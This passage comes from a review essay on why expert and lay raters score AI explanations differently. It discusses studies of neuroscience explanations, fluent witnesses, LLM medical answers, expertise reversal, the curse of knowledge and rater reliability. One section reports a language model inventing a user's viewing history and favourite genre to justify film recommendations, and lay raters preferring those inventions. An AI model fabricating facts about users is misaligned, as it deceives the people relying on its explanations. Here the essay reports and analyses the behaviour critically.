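A more awkward criticism is that the groups differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience. The experts were on average seven years older than either of the other groups, and nobody knows how the 81 novices came to take part. The experts' resistance could therefore come from age, education or interests instead of knowledge of neuroscience. The replication has a similar problem, because its scale of expertise starts with school diplomas and reaches neuroscience only at the fifth of six levels, so much of what it measures is general education.

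The laypeople may also have been partly right. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor acknowledge the objection that the added material may have improved the explanations in some way, even though experts judged that it explained nothing. If it is true that an effect shows up on brain scans, a reader who is told so at least learns that researchers have looked for it there.

*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. Väth and colleagues describe the effect it found on laypeople's ratings as mild, though highly significant.

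### Fluent witnesses

Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, tested whether delivery alone, without added content such as neuroscience, can make a speaker seem more knowledgeable. In three experiments, 1,853 mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a witness testified that DNA from the victim's car door matched the defendant's. Jurors who were more satisfied with the explanation consistently rated the witness as more expert. That doesn't show which caused which, since people may also like an explanation more if they already think highly of the speaker.

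In the third experiment, 738 jurors read one of two versions of the testimony, with the same conclusion, the same grounds for it and almost the same length. In one version, the witness was less clear and confident and kept saying "like". The clearer version raised average satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 on a seven-point scale and the witness's perceived expertise by about a third of a point, but it had no overall effect on verdicts.

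The jurors' inference was reasonable, because a witness who hesitates may be unsure. The same inference is much less reliable for text from a language model, which can write just as smoothly without facts to support what it writes.

### Invented tastes in films

Participants in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* read this kind of text. The study's system recommended films by following links, such as from a film the user had watched to its genre and then to another film. The baseline explanation reported the link in about one sentence. In the version people liked most, the language model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, because it had no information about the user's viewing history or the link.

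Each of the 216 participants rated only one of five versions. This version averaged 3.63 out of 5 across six statements, and the baseline averaged 3.12. Across all five groups, participants agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them notice when a recommendation was wrong.

Participants may have been responding to length or reading difficulty rather than to the inventions themselves. Longer texts got higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46), as did texts that were harder to read. The baseline was the only version based on the actual link, but it was also the shortest, which may have lowered its ratings. Participants were also judging recommendations for somebody else, whereas a real user would know whether a claim about her own tastes, such as that she loves westerns, was true.

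The study had no expert group, and expertise would have helped little, because a specialist in recommender systems who saw only the text could not have known what the user liked either. The results are good evidence that lay approval doesn't guarantee truth, but no evidence that an expert panel would have done better, unless the experts could also see the system's records.

### Inaccurate medical answers

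Medicine allows a more direct comparison, because physicians can judge the content from what they already know. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on HealthTap, an online platform. Four practising physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The model dates from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe current models.

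One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor on the platform said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The model said the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. That answer could easily sound like sensible caution to a layperson.

The researchers then showed laypeople a mixture of answers by doctors, accurate answers by the model and inaccurate ones. In an experiment, 98 participants tried to tell which answers came from a doctor and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. They also found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', even when the model's were inaccurate. The doctors' answers scored 4.32 out of 5, the model's accurate answers 4.53 and its inaccurate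 ones 4.56.

In a second experiment, 96 people rated the inaccurate answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The three sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability measure, so neither can explain the result. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and broken sentences, which may have lowered their ratings.

Two details make the finding less alarming. An answer could count as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong. Also, only the model's answers were sorted by the physicians' verdicts, so the doctors' answers used for comparison may have contained mistakes too.

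Even so, this is the strongest support for the view so far, because the physicians saw a difference in accuracy that the laypeople's trust hardly reflected. But Shekar and colleagues also found that experts rated the model's answers significantly higher when they did not know the source, so experts' scores, too, can evidently depend in part on who seems to have written the text.

### Whether experts reward what they already believe

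Experts can go wrong even when they don't know the author. The main objection to the view is that experts' knowledge consists of beliefs, and they may give a text a high score merely because it agrees with those beliefs.

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues designed an experiment to separate an explanation's agreement with prior knowledge from its faithfulness to the model. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend or reject AI models that classify images. In the medical task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

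Each explanation consisted of a highlighted area of the image, which the model had supposedly used, and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which a simple model built from the explanation gives about the same output as the real model. An explanation therefore describes the model's behaviour well at a score of 0.95 and hardly at all at 0.05.

The researchers invented the models and drew the highlighted areas by hand so that they could vary the area and the score independently. The area was either medically sensible or irrelevant, and the score was either very high or very low. The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much average trust in the X-ray models rose with each change.

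| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible instead of irrelevant area, high score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| Sensible instead of irrelevant area, low score | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| High instead of low score, sensible area | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant area | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The doctors' trust depended mainly on the highlighted area. One wrote that the heat maps mattered more than any score. A student said they relied on the score because they had no way to know whether the highlighted part of the lung was correct.

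In a second task, Han and colleagues reversed the roles by teaching the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The students' trust now depended on the highlighted area, with rises of 1.5 and 1.05 points, while the doctors' trust hardly did (−0.1 and 0.25). The habit therefore seems to come with knowledge of the subject, even newly learned, rather than with being a doctor.

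Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts on agreement with what they know. The claim about experts has much better support. On the X-rays, the students barely reacted to the faithfulness score, and the doctors reacted to it more than the students did when the area was sensible. Across both tasks, only one of the four tests of whether laypeople followed the score was significant after correction for the 36 tests in the study.

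The statistics also contain slips. The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, although 0.05 ÷ 36 is about 0.0014. For the effect of the highlighted area on doctors, the appendix lists the same test results for the X-rays as for another butterfly task, which looks like a copying error. The differences among doctors are large enough that the pattern probably holds, but the exact p-values are not very reliable.

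If the faithfulness score is high and the highlighted area is irrelevant, the explanation has exposed a real fault, because the model is relying on an irrelevant area. A doctor who rejects the model for that reason is catching a fault that the student can't see. The 1.81 points in the top row therefore mostly count in the experts' favour.

The doctors' ratings in the row below are harder to defend. With a score of 0.05, the highlighted area reveals almost nothing about the model, so whether the area is sensible should not affect trust. It still changed the doctors' trust by 1.11 points, about 60% as much as when the score was high. The students avoided this error only because they didn't know which area was sensible.

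Other research supports the same conclusion. Väth and colleagues cite evidence that experts tend to overestimate their understanding of their own field, and that biology professors were less accurate on statements that contradicted basic principles than on those that fitted them. The AI students who were impressed by unreadable Q-values may be another example.

### How a defender can reply

A defender can accept all of this and point out that comparing a claim with prior knowledge is how people find errors in the first place. The method works well as long as the knowledge is mostly right. Suppose an explanation-writing system produces 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 false, and an expert whose beliefs are right 90% of the time accepts whatever agrees with them. These numbers are invented, but the result is instructive:

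| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 72 | 8 |
| False claims | 2 | 18 |

Of the 74 claims the expert accepts, 97% are true, so her approval is strong evidence. Her objections are less reliable, because 8 of the 26 claims she rejects, or 31%, are also true. They become even less reliable when the truth is surprising more often. For example, the German loan model counted a "critical" credit history in the applicant's favour, and a loan officer would probably reject the faithful explanation as an obvious mistake.

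This reply therefore holds for factual correctness but not for faithfulness. A physician learns in training what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but not which parts of the image a particular neural network used, so an explanation that matches her own reasoning may describe that network badly.

The failed prediction in the replication is easier to answer. Careful laypeople can see from the text alone that an explanation repeats the finding in other words, so experts had little room to do better. Judging whether a remark about the frontal lobe is relevant does take knowledge, and there expertise made a difference. On this reading, experts have an advantage only with faults that take special knowledge to recognise. Feustel and colleagues' chart explanations with reversed effects fit this reading less well, because laypeople also leaned towards the correct templates there.

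The reply also narrows the view, which can't explain a rating gap over a text with no errors or one whose faults anybody could see. To explain a gap this way, a defender would have to show that the low scores went to texts with identifiable mistakes, and none of these studies had both groups mark the claims they thought were wrong. Such marks would be more useful than the scores, because an expert who writes that the chart's bars point the other way makes a claim a colleague can check, whereas a 2 out of 5 could reflect an error, a surprising truth or a dislike of the prose.

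## The view that experts want a different explanation

An expert may also give a text a 2 because she has no use for it, even if it is all true. For example, the engineer who trained the loan model already knew that long loans count against applicants. She wants to know how much risk each extra month adds, and the letter to the refused applicant leaves that out. If the applicant gives the letter a 5 for usefulness and the engineer gives it a 2, both ratings are right.

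*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an account of explanation from social science that would explain why experts and non-experts rate explanations differently. In this account, an explainer tries to fill the gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for some purpose. The same sentence can fill one reader's gap but not another's, so an explanation's usefulness can only be judged for a particular reader.

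This view leads to different advice for developers than the last one. If the expert has found a mistake, the developer should correct it for everyone. But if the expert only wanted more detail, the developer should leave the applicant's letter alone and perhaps write a second text for engineers. Adding the detail to the letter would please the panel but could make the letter worse for the applicant, who has to act on it.

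### When help becomes a burden

The best evidence that the same text can help a beginner and hinder someone more advanced comes from research on teaching. In 2003 the educational psychologists Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller named this the expertise reversal effect. In some of the experiments behind it, trainee electricians studied circuit diagrams with or without written explanations. Beginners learned more with the explanations, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagram alone.

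The usual account starts from working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. A beginner looking at a circuit has to work out what each part does and how the parts connect, and this uses up most of that capacity. An explanation gives her some of this information, so she has more capacity left to learn how the circuit behaves.

With practice, she stores the whole pattern in long-term memory and recognises the circuit at a glance. The explanation now repeats what she knows. It would do no harm if she could ignore it, but because it is on the page, she reads it and matches each sentence to the diagram and to her own understanding. That matching takes up working memory without helping her. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes the same problem with worked examples, which can force advanced learners to compare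 someone else's steps with a procedure they already carry out fluently.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning and the Brain, gives their main figures. Among learners with little prior knowledge, those who received more guidance did 0.505 standard deviations better than those who received less, but among learners with a lot of prior knowledge, they did 0.428 standard deviations worse.

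Compared with weak guidance, strong guidance raises beginners' test scores by 0.505 standard deviations and lowers advanced learners' scores by 0.428, a difference in differences of about −0.93. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong guidance does better than about 69% of beginners with weak guidance. For advanced learners, the figure is only about 33%. None of the comparisons of AI explanations so far has clearly shown such a reversal.

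However, these results are about how much people learned, whereas ratings are opinions, and people can learn little from a text they enjoyed. The burden of redundant material also builds up over a lesson, while a physician who reads one unnecessary paragraph loses a few seconds and can skip the next one.

Kalyuga cautions that "expert" here refers to knowledge of a narrow task, not high-level professional skill. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* is an extreme case. In that experiment, 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis and then worked with a computer program on the subject. The "experts" were students chosen at random to get an introduction with extra examples and illustrations. The program either included explanations or left them out. The effect of the explanations reversed between the two groups on a test of transfer, which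 means applying knowledge to new problems, but not on a test of retention.

This comparison is cleaner than most in the field because participants were randomly assigned to become experts. Age, education and interests therefore can't explain the result, though they might in the neuroscience experiments. The result also shows that a small difference in knowledge can change what helps a reader. Ten years of professional practice wouldn't necessarily have a larger effect of the same kind, since professionals have also had that time to get better at skimming.

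### Rating on someone else's behalf

Experts' own needs don't fully explain their ratings. Experts also tend to overestimate what a beginner can follow, a bias called the curse of knowledge. This can distort their ratings even when a developer asks them to rate the text for a beginner.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* describes four experiments in which participants studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated what percentage of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made people worse at judging what novices knew, apparently because they could no longer use their own struggle with a question as a sign that others would struggle too. In earlier research, explicitly warning people to avoid this curse of knowledge had not reduced it.

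In 1999 Pamela Hinds found the same problem with skills. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, people predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple operations on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. Her first study compared experts, intermediate users and novices. In the second, she created the difference in expertise herself, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the kind of person who becomes an expert. Techniques for correcting the bias did little for the experts, and people with intermediate experience seemed to make better predictions.

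An expert panel could therefore favour technical text because its members find plain text redundant when rating for themselves, or because they underestimate how hard technical text is when rating for beginners. Either could explain why self-rated experts found a robot's Q-values useful, since a rating of "useful" doesn't record whom the rater had in mind.

### What each group asks for

The argument so far gives reasons to expect that experts and lay raters want different things. Liao and colleagues asked both groups, surveying 35 AI experts, nearly all of them researchers, and 32 Mechanical Turk workers who reported owning financial assets. Few of the workers knew much about explainable AI, so each first did a short training exercise on the 12 qualities in the survey. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how important each quality would be for various tasks. Each expert considered one of five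 applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and the workers considered an AI system that helps with personal investments.

The table covers eight of the qualities. The averages are for the five kinds of task that both groups rated. They leave out improving the model, which only experts rated.

| The explanation should ... | AI experts | Lay raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| be faithful to how the AI works | 4.25 | 4.38 | 0.13 |
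| be open about its own limits | 4.29 | 4.25 | −0.04 |
| show how certain the AI is | 4.14 | 4.26 | 0.12 |
| be easy to understand | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 |
| suit the reader's needs and preferences | 3.23 | 3.88 | 0.65 |
| fit what the reader already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 | 0.48 |
| give only necessary information | 3.45 | 2.98 | −0.47 |
| contain something new or surprising | 2.83 | 3.04 | 0.21 |

On the other four qualities, the groups differed by a third of a point or less. They put the 12 qualities in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, and rated the same three highest. Neither group was more demanding overall (p = 0.51), but the pattern of their ratings differed (p = 0.002).

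This is much more agreement than we would expect if the view were right. The low ratings for novelty are especially hard to reconcile with the view. If experts mark down simple explanations because they learn nothing new from them, we might expect them to care about new information, but they put it last.

The experts may have been thinking of someone else, though, because the survey described each task as one that a stakeholder carries out, such as an investor deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Their answers may then be guesses about investors, with the problems that Hinds found. If so, the table is a warning for anyone who writes for the public, because the experts cared more about brevity than the lay raters did, who put it last, and much less about fitting the text to the reader.

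The task affected ratings more than the group did. Experts rated ease of understanding 4.20 for someone finding out what a system can do and 3.49 for someone auditing it, a drop of 0.71. Lay raters gave 4.28 and 3.72, a drop of 0.56. Both drops are several times the gap of 0.16 between the groups. Liao and colleagues suggest that people finding out what a system can do want to take in the explanation quickly, whereas an auditor has to be thorough. That fits the idea that usefulness depends on a reader's purpose, but it gives less support to sorting readers by their training.

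Agreement about qualities also doesn't show that people want the same explanations. An engineer and an investor could both give a 4 to "fits what the reader already knows" and then disagree about every text they read. Researchers have to show them actual explanations to find out whether they want different ones.

### A sentence, a graph and a chart

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, showed 66 people three explanations of the same book recommendation. The first was a sentence explaining, for example, that the system suggested *Howl's Moving Castle* because it was similar to three books in the person's reading history. The second was a graph that linked books with readers in common and used colour to show similarities between them. The third was a SHAP chart, which showed each feature's weight in the recommendation.

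Delarue and colleagues classed 23 participants as experts, 32 as "insiders" with moderate knowledge and 11 as non-experts, based on their self-reported familiarity with AI. Experts found the sentence more usable than the chart (p = 0.006) or the graph (p = 0.008), the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted something more technical. Insiders also found the sentence more usable than the chart. Across all three formats, expertise had no clear effect on usability ratings (p = 0.40).

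It also had no clear effect on which format people preferred (p = 0.84). Of the 66 people who ranked the three formats, 29 put the graph first, and more than half put the SHAP chart last.

With only 11 non-experts, the study could easily have missed a real difference. For the same reason, the two groups may not actually disagree, even though experts clearly rated the sentence above the graph and non-experts did not. The usability score was also rough because it combined only two statements, and people's ratings of the two were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.48, where 1 is perfect). One of the statements was that "most people would learn to read this explanation very quickly", so experts who agreed with it were predicting how other people would do. Contrary to what the curse of knowledge would suggest, they did not assume that most people would manage the graph as easily as the sentence.

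Perhaps knowledge of AI was the wrong kind of knowledge to compare. Before the main study, Delarue and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an earlier version of the graph. People who knew the recommended book or its author tended to judge the recommendation at once. Those who didn't know the book asked about its author and genre, or said they couldn't tell whether the recommendation was good. This happened at every level of AI expertise. What people needed from the explanation depended on what they had read, so an AI researcher who had never heard of the author was in the same position as any other novice.

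### Ten people and a diabetes text

A medical text is a better test, because a physician's training covers the subject of the explanation. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about diabetes. It finds relevant passages in trusted sources and has GPT-4o mini rewrite them at a sixth-grade reading level (age 11 or 12). The system then scores the text with a formula based on word and sentence length, and the model rewrites it again if it is too hard.

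Ten people, five of them with a medical or healthcare background, used the system and gave 49 ratings. Ease of understanding averaged 4.78 among the non-medical participants and 3.50 among the medical ones. This difference appears to fit the view's prediction. Kafle and colleagues expected it because they had written for laypeople, and clinically trained readers might find the answers not detailed enough.

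The numbers don't support it. The average of all 49 ratings was 4.76, which is hardly below the non-medical average, so the medical group can have given very few of them. If m is the number of medical ratings, then

3.50m + 4.78(49 − m) = 4.76 × 49

which gives m ≈ 0.8. Allowing for rounding in the published averages, m must be 1. But participants rated on a five-point scale, and a single rating can't be 3.50. Two ratings could average 3.50, for example a 3 and a 4, but the other 47 would then have to average 4.81 to produce the overall figure, not 4.78. At least one of the published numbers is therefore wrong. If the medical participants had given half the ratings, the overall average would have been about 4.1.

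Unless the error is large, the 3.50 comes from only one or two ratings, so it is very weak evidence. The same is true of the finding that the two groups trusted the answers almost equally (4.00 and 4.02). Participants also rated only the simplified answers, so even a larger medical group could not have shown whether clinicians would prefer the originals.

It is also odd that the low score was for ease of understanding. Clinicians have no trouble understanding a sentence like "The body does not use insulin well", which comes from the model answer in Kafle and colleagues' instructions. A clinician who gave such a text a 3 for ease was probably objecting to something else about it.

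One possible complaint is that the system's list of about 30 replacements for medical terms turns "glycated haemoglobin" into "blood sugar test". Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, whereas a finger-prick test measures the current level. A doctor would want the distinction kept, and so should a newly diagnosed patient, who will probably have both tests and could mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

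Here the expert does want a different text, but she is also pointing out a fault in this one. A low score for a simplified text can therefore reflect the expert's taste about one sentence and a real fault in another. Which it is depends on what the missing detail would change for the intended reader. Knowing the extra risk per month of a loan would probably change nothing for an applicant who already knows to ask for a shorter one, but knowing the difference between two blood tests might change what a patient does.

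### Easy texts and overconfident readers

An easy text may be bad for laypeople in a way they can't notice, even if they are right to prefer it for themselves and experts do want a different one. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople short texts that argued for claims about medical issues. One version was full of technical terms and the other replaced them with familiar words, but the issue was equally complex in both. After reading the easy version, people agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgement and were less interested in consulting an expert.

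The non-experts had understood the argument, but that did not mean they could judge it. A reader can follow every step of an argument for a treatment without knowing that a larger trial found the opposite.

The effect also appears with real articles, not just texts that researchers wrote for the purpose. Scharrer and her colleagues used articles for the public and for experts in a later study of 73 people in Germany, which Fradera summarised for the British Psychological Society. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the paper's finding that readers were more inclined to "trust more in their own judgment" after the popular articles. The researchers suspect that a simplified account makes people feel they have a fairly complete picture. The University of Cologne's *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate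 their ability* similarly reports that simpler video summaries of research improved comprehension but also led viewers to overrate their own competence.

This is a serious objection to letting lay ratings decide, because readers who feel well informed will rate a text as very useful, and they may be overconfident. But it is a poor argument for giving lay readers the expert's text. Hard prose makes people less confident partly because they don't understand it, and an applicant needs to understand her refusal letter to challenge it.

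Harder prose may not make people more careful. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues had 1,467 lay readers each read four short summaries that varied in how easy and how scientific they were. A scientific style mattered more for trust than easiness did. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because trusting a text is different from trusting one's own judgement of it. But it suggests that making a text sound more technical to put readers on their guard could lead them to trust it more.

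A better remedy is to keep the words plain and state what the explanation leaves out. A loan letter could add that it lists only the main reasons, that the model may have combined them in ways the letter doesn't show, and that the applicant can ask a person to review the decision. Neither group is likely to resent this, since both experts and lay raters in the survey by Liao and colleagues placed openness about limits among the top three qualities.

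*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reviews experiments in which researchers told readers that a claim was disputed or that its subject was very complex. Each warning weakened the persuasive effect of easy wording but did not remove it. Easy wording made claims more persuasive even when they came from a source that was obviously not credible.

The 43 participants in the 2021 study were students who firmly believed that human activity is the main cause of climate change. They read easy and difficult texts, some supporting that belief and some contradicting it. Easy wording made a difference only when the claim agreed with what they already believed. When a claim contradicted their belief, they seem to have remembered how little they knew, even if the wording was simple. The finding is tentative because the study was so small, but it suggests that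 readers are least careful with plain texts that tell them what they expect. Warnings may therefore matter most in such texts, for example a letter that wrongly blames a refusal on a "critical" credit history.

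## The view that study design creates much of the gap

A sceptic could argue that experts and lay raters score a text differently partly because studies ask them different questions, whereas both accounts so far assume the cause is what the raters know. Suppose a researcher splits laypeople at random into two groups, asks one group whether a medical answer is accurate, and asks the other whether it is easy to read. The two averages will probably differ, although nobody is an expert. If the researcher had asked physicians about accuracy and patients about ease, the same difference would have looked like an effect of medical training.

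On this view, many reported gaps between experts and non-experts come largely from study design. Researchers often ask the two groups different questions, recruit them in different ways and rely on a few raters who disagree among themselves. Sceptics can accept that physicians know far more medicine than patients do, but they object that these comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from that knowledge, which could be very little.

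### Different questions for each group

The clearest example is *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI answers to 30 questions posted on a medical forum. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

The two groups had no question in common. Physicians scored the answers on accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, potential harm and whether they conveyed the right urgency. Laypeople scored them on ease of understanding, trustworthiness and actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take).

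| Rated on | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Potential harm (physicians, lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
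| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians distinguished between the models, while the laypeople found them all about equally good. That is true of the laypeople's trust ratings, which differ by only 0.15 points across the models. But on actionability, the laypeople rated ChatGPT-5 higher than Gemini by 0.71 points, a larger gap than the 0.54 points between the same two models in the physicians' accuracy ratings. The physicians also barely distinguished the models on logical consistency.

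Whether the groups agree also depends on which questions one compares. Physicians rating completeness and laypeople rating actionability both put ChatGPT-5 first and Gemini last. When the same laypeople rated the same answers for ease, they put the models in the opposite order. Fuller answers probably take more effort to read, so physicians might have done the same if asked about ease.

Using correlations avoids comparing averages on different questions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the two groups tend to rate the same answers highly. Afolabi and colleagues calculated correlations for each model over its 30 answers. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

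| Laypeople's rating | Physicians' rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Accuracy | −0.37* | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Ease | Completeness | −0.38* | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Ease | Logical consistency | 0.41* | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Trust | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47* |
| Trust | Completeness | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Trust | Logical consistency | 0.50* | 0.11 | 0.45* |
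| Actionability | Accuracy | −0.19 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Actionability | Completeness | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Actionability | Logical consistency | 0.17 | 0.38* | 0.23 |

Including those for harm and urgency, eight of the 45 correlations reach p < 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about two. None of the eight would pass a standard correction for 45 tests, so the negative correlations for ChatGPT-5, which Afolabi and colleagues emphasise, are weak evidence that accurate answers are harder to read.

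The most consistent pattern is for logical consistency, where all nine correlations are positive and average 0.29, compared with 0.03 for accuracy. Logical consistency is the quality on the physicians' list that a layperson can most easily judge from the text alone. The sceptic can argue that the groups came closest to agreeing where their questions overlapped most. But the same pattern would appear if laypeople can't judge accuracy, as the view that experts catch faults predicts.

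### A perfect score from experts

The gap is much larger in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, April 2026), which compared physicians' answers with answers that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models had written or reworded. Experts scored accuracy, style and linguistic precision, while patients scored trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone.

One set of physician-written answers came from US government health websites. Experts gave these answers an average of 5.00 out of 5 for trust, tone and comprehensibility, with a standard deviation of zero for each. Patients gave them 2.50, 2.30 and 2.10, respectively.

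It is doubtful that experts rated these answers at all. The form Barone and colleagues gave the experts has a space only for a "model-generated-answer", though they never say that they fixed the score at 5. They also call physicians "the epistemic reference" and mention "simulated expert assessment" in one passage. A second set of physician-written answers also got 5.00 with zero spread on all three qualities. However, Barone and colleagues describe a panel of medical professionals, and a few of the models' answers also got perfect scores, so the experts may really have been unanimous.

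The other expert averages are also doubtful, because each probably comes from only two scores. Almost all of their standard deviations are 0, 0.71, 1.41, 2.12 or 2.83, the values that two whole-number scores produce when they differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. One entry, an average of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. It is safest to treat the 5.00 as a reference value and not to count the difference as a rating gap.

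The patients' scores are more informative. Patients rated the second set, doctors' replies to individual patients on a consultation website, between 4.60 and 4.70. If the expert score stays at 5, the apparent gap shrinks from 2.5–2.9 points to 0.3–0.4. The two sets score about the same on difficulty formulas based on word and sentence length, so those lengths don't explain the change. Patients may prefer a reply to someone's question over a page written for everybody.

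### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

Even with the same questions, two panels can seem to disagree because each panel's scores are noisy. The reliability of a panel's average scores is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the texts, as that panel sees them, and not the raters' slips and quirks. The effect on a correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

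where x and y are the two panels' scores. Random errors in one panel's scores have nothing to do with errors in the other's, so they don't add to the variation that the two sets of scores share. But they do make each set more spread out. A correlation divides the shared variation by the spread of both sets, so it gets smaller.

Suppose the true correlation between expert and lay ratings is 0.6, and the two sets of ratings have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.20 = 0.27, and a researcher might conclude that experts and laypeople have little in common when they largely agree.

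The panels in the study by Afolabi and colleagues were about this noisy. The reliability of the averages was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, so even a perfect correlation would show up as only about 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.6 as about 0.3. With 30 answers, a correlation has to reach 0.36 to be significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.6 about two times out of three. The correlations without an asterisk in the table are therefore poor evidence that the groups disagree. Noise may weaken the correlations slightly less than these figures suggest, because the reliability measure is also lower when one panel member is uniformly stricter, which doesn't weaken a correlation between averages.

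The formula is useful as a warning, but running it backwards can't reliably recover the true correlation when ratings are noisy. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation between trust and logical consistency was 0.502, and dividing it by 0.495 gives 1.01, which is impossible. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, warns that the usual method treats reliabilities as known when they are themselves estimates. For the physicians, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 0.59. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes simulations in which the true correlation was 0.80 but corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

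Using more raters would make the average scores more reliable. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). By this formula, the panels' figures imply a reliability of about 0.16 for one physician and 0.09 for one layperson. The panels would therefore have needed about 21 physicians and 40 laypeople, instead of the 5 and 10 they had, to reach a reliability of 0.8.

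Low agreement is common in other studies too. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, where all the raters were laypeople, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.043 and 0.111 among people who saw the same version. Experts don't necessarily agree more. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* cites a 2021 study in which alpha ranged from −0.08 to 0.31 among groups of experts who judged explanations from medical AI.

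Random noise doesn't push a group's average up or down, so it can't explain a gap that keeps appearing in the same direction. But a small panel's average depends heavily on who is in it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for their handling of boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. A researcher who had recruited only one of these two could have found experts generous or harsh, depending on which one it was.

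### Groups that differ in more than expertise

Recruiting more people doesn't help if the groups differ in some way other than expertise that affects their ratings. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 150 ordinary users with 23 licensed therapists. The users came from Prolific and received $10 for a survey of about 15 minutes. The therapists came through mailing lists and personal contacts, and received only a chance to win a $100 gift card.

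These arrangements attract different kinds of people. A paid worker gains by finishing quickly and may read less closely, while a therapist who takes part for almost nothing is probably interested in the subject. Therapists who pass a survey on to colleagues may also recruit people who think as they do. The users were also younger than the therapists (about 60% were under 35, compared with 39%), and fewer had a professional degree or doctorate (23%, compared with all of the therapists).

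If the therapists had been stricter, their training could have been the reason, but so could their age, their interest in the subject or a wish to defend their profession. Statistical adjustment can separate these influences only if the groups overlap enough, for example if some therapists have only a high-school education, and none in this study did.

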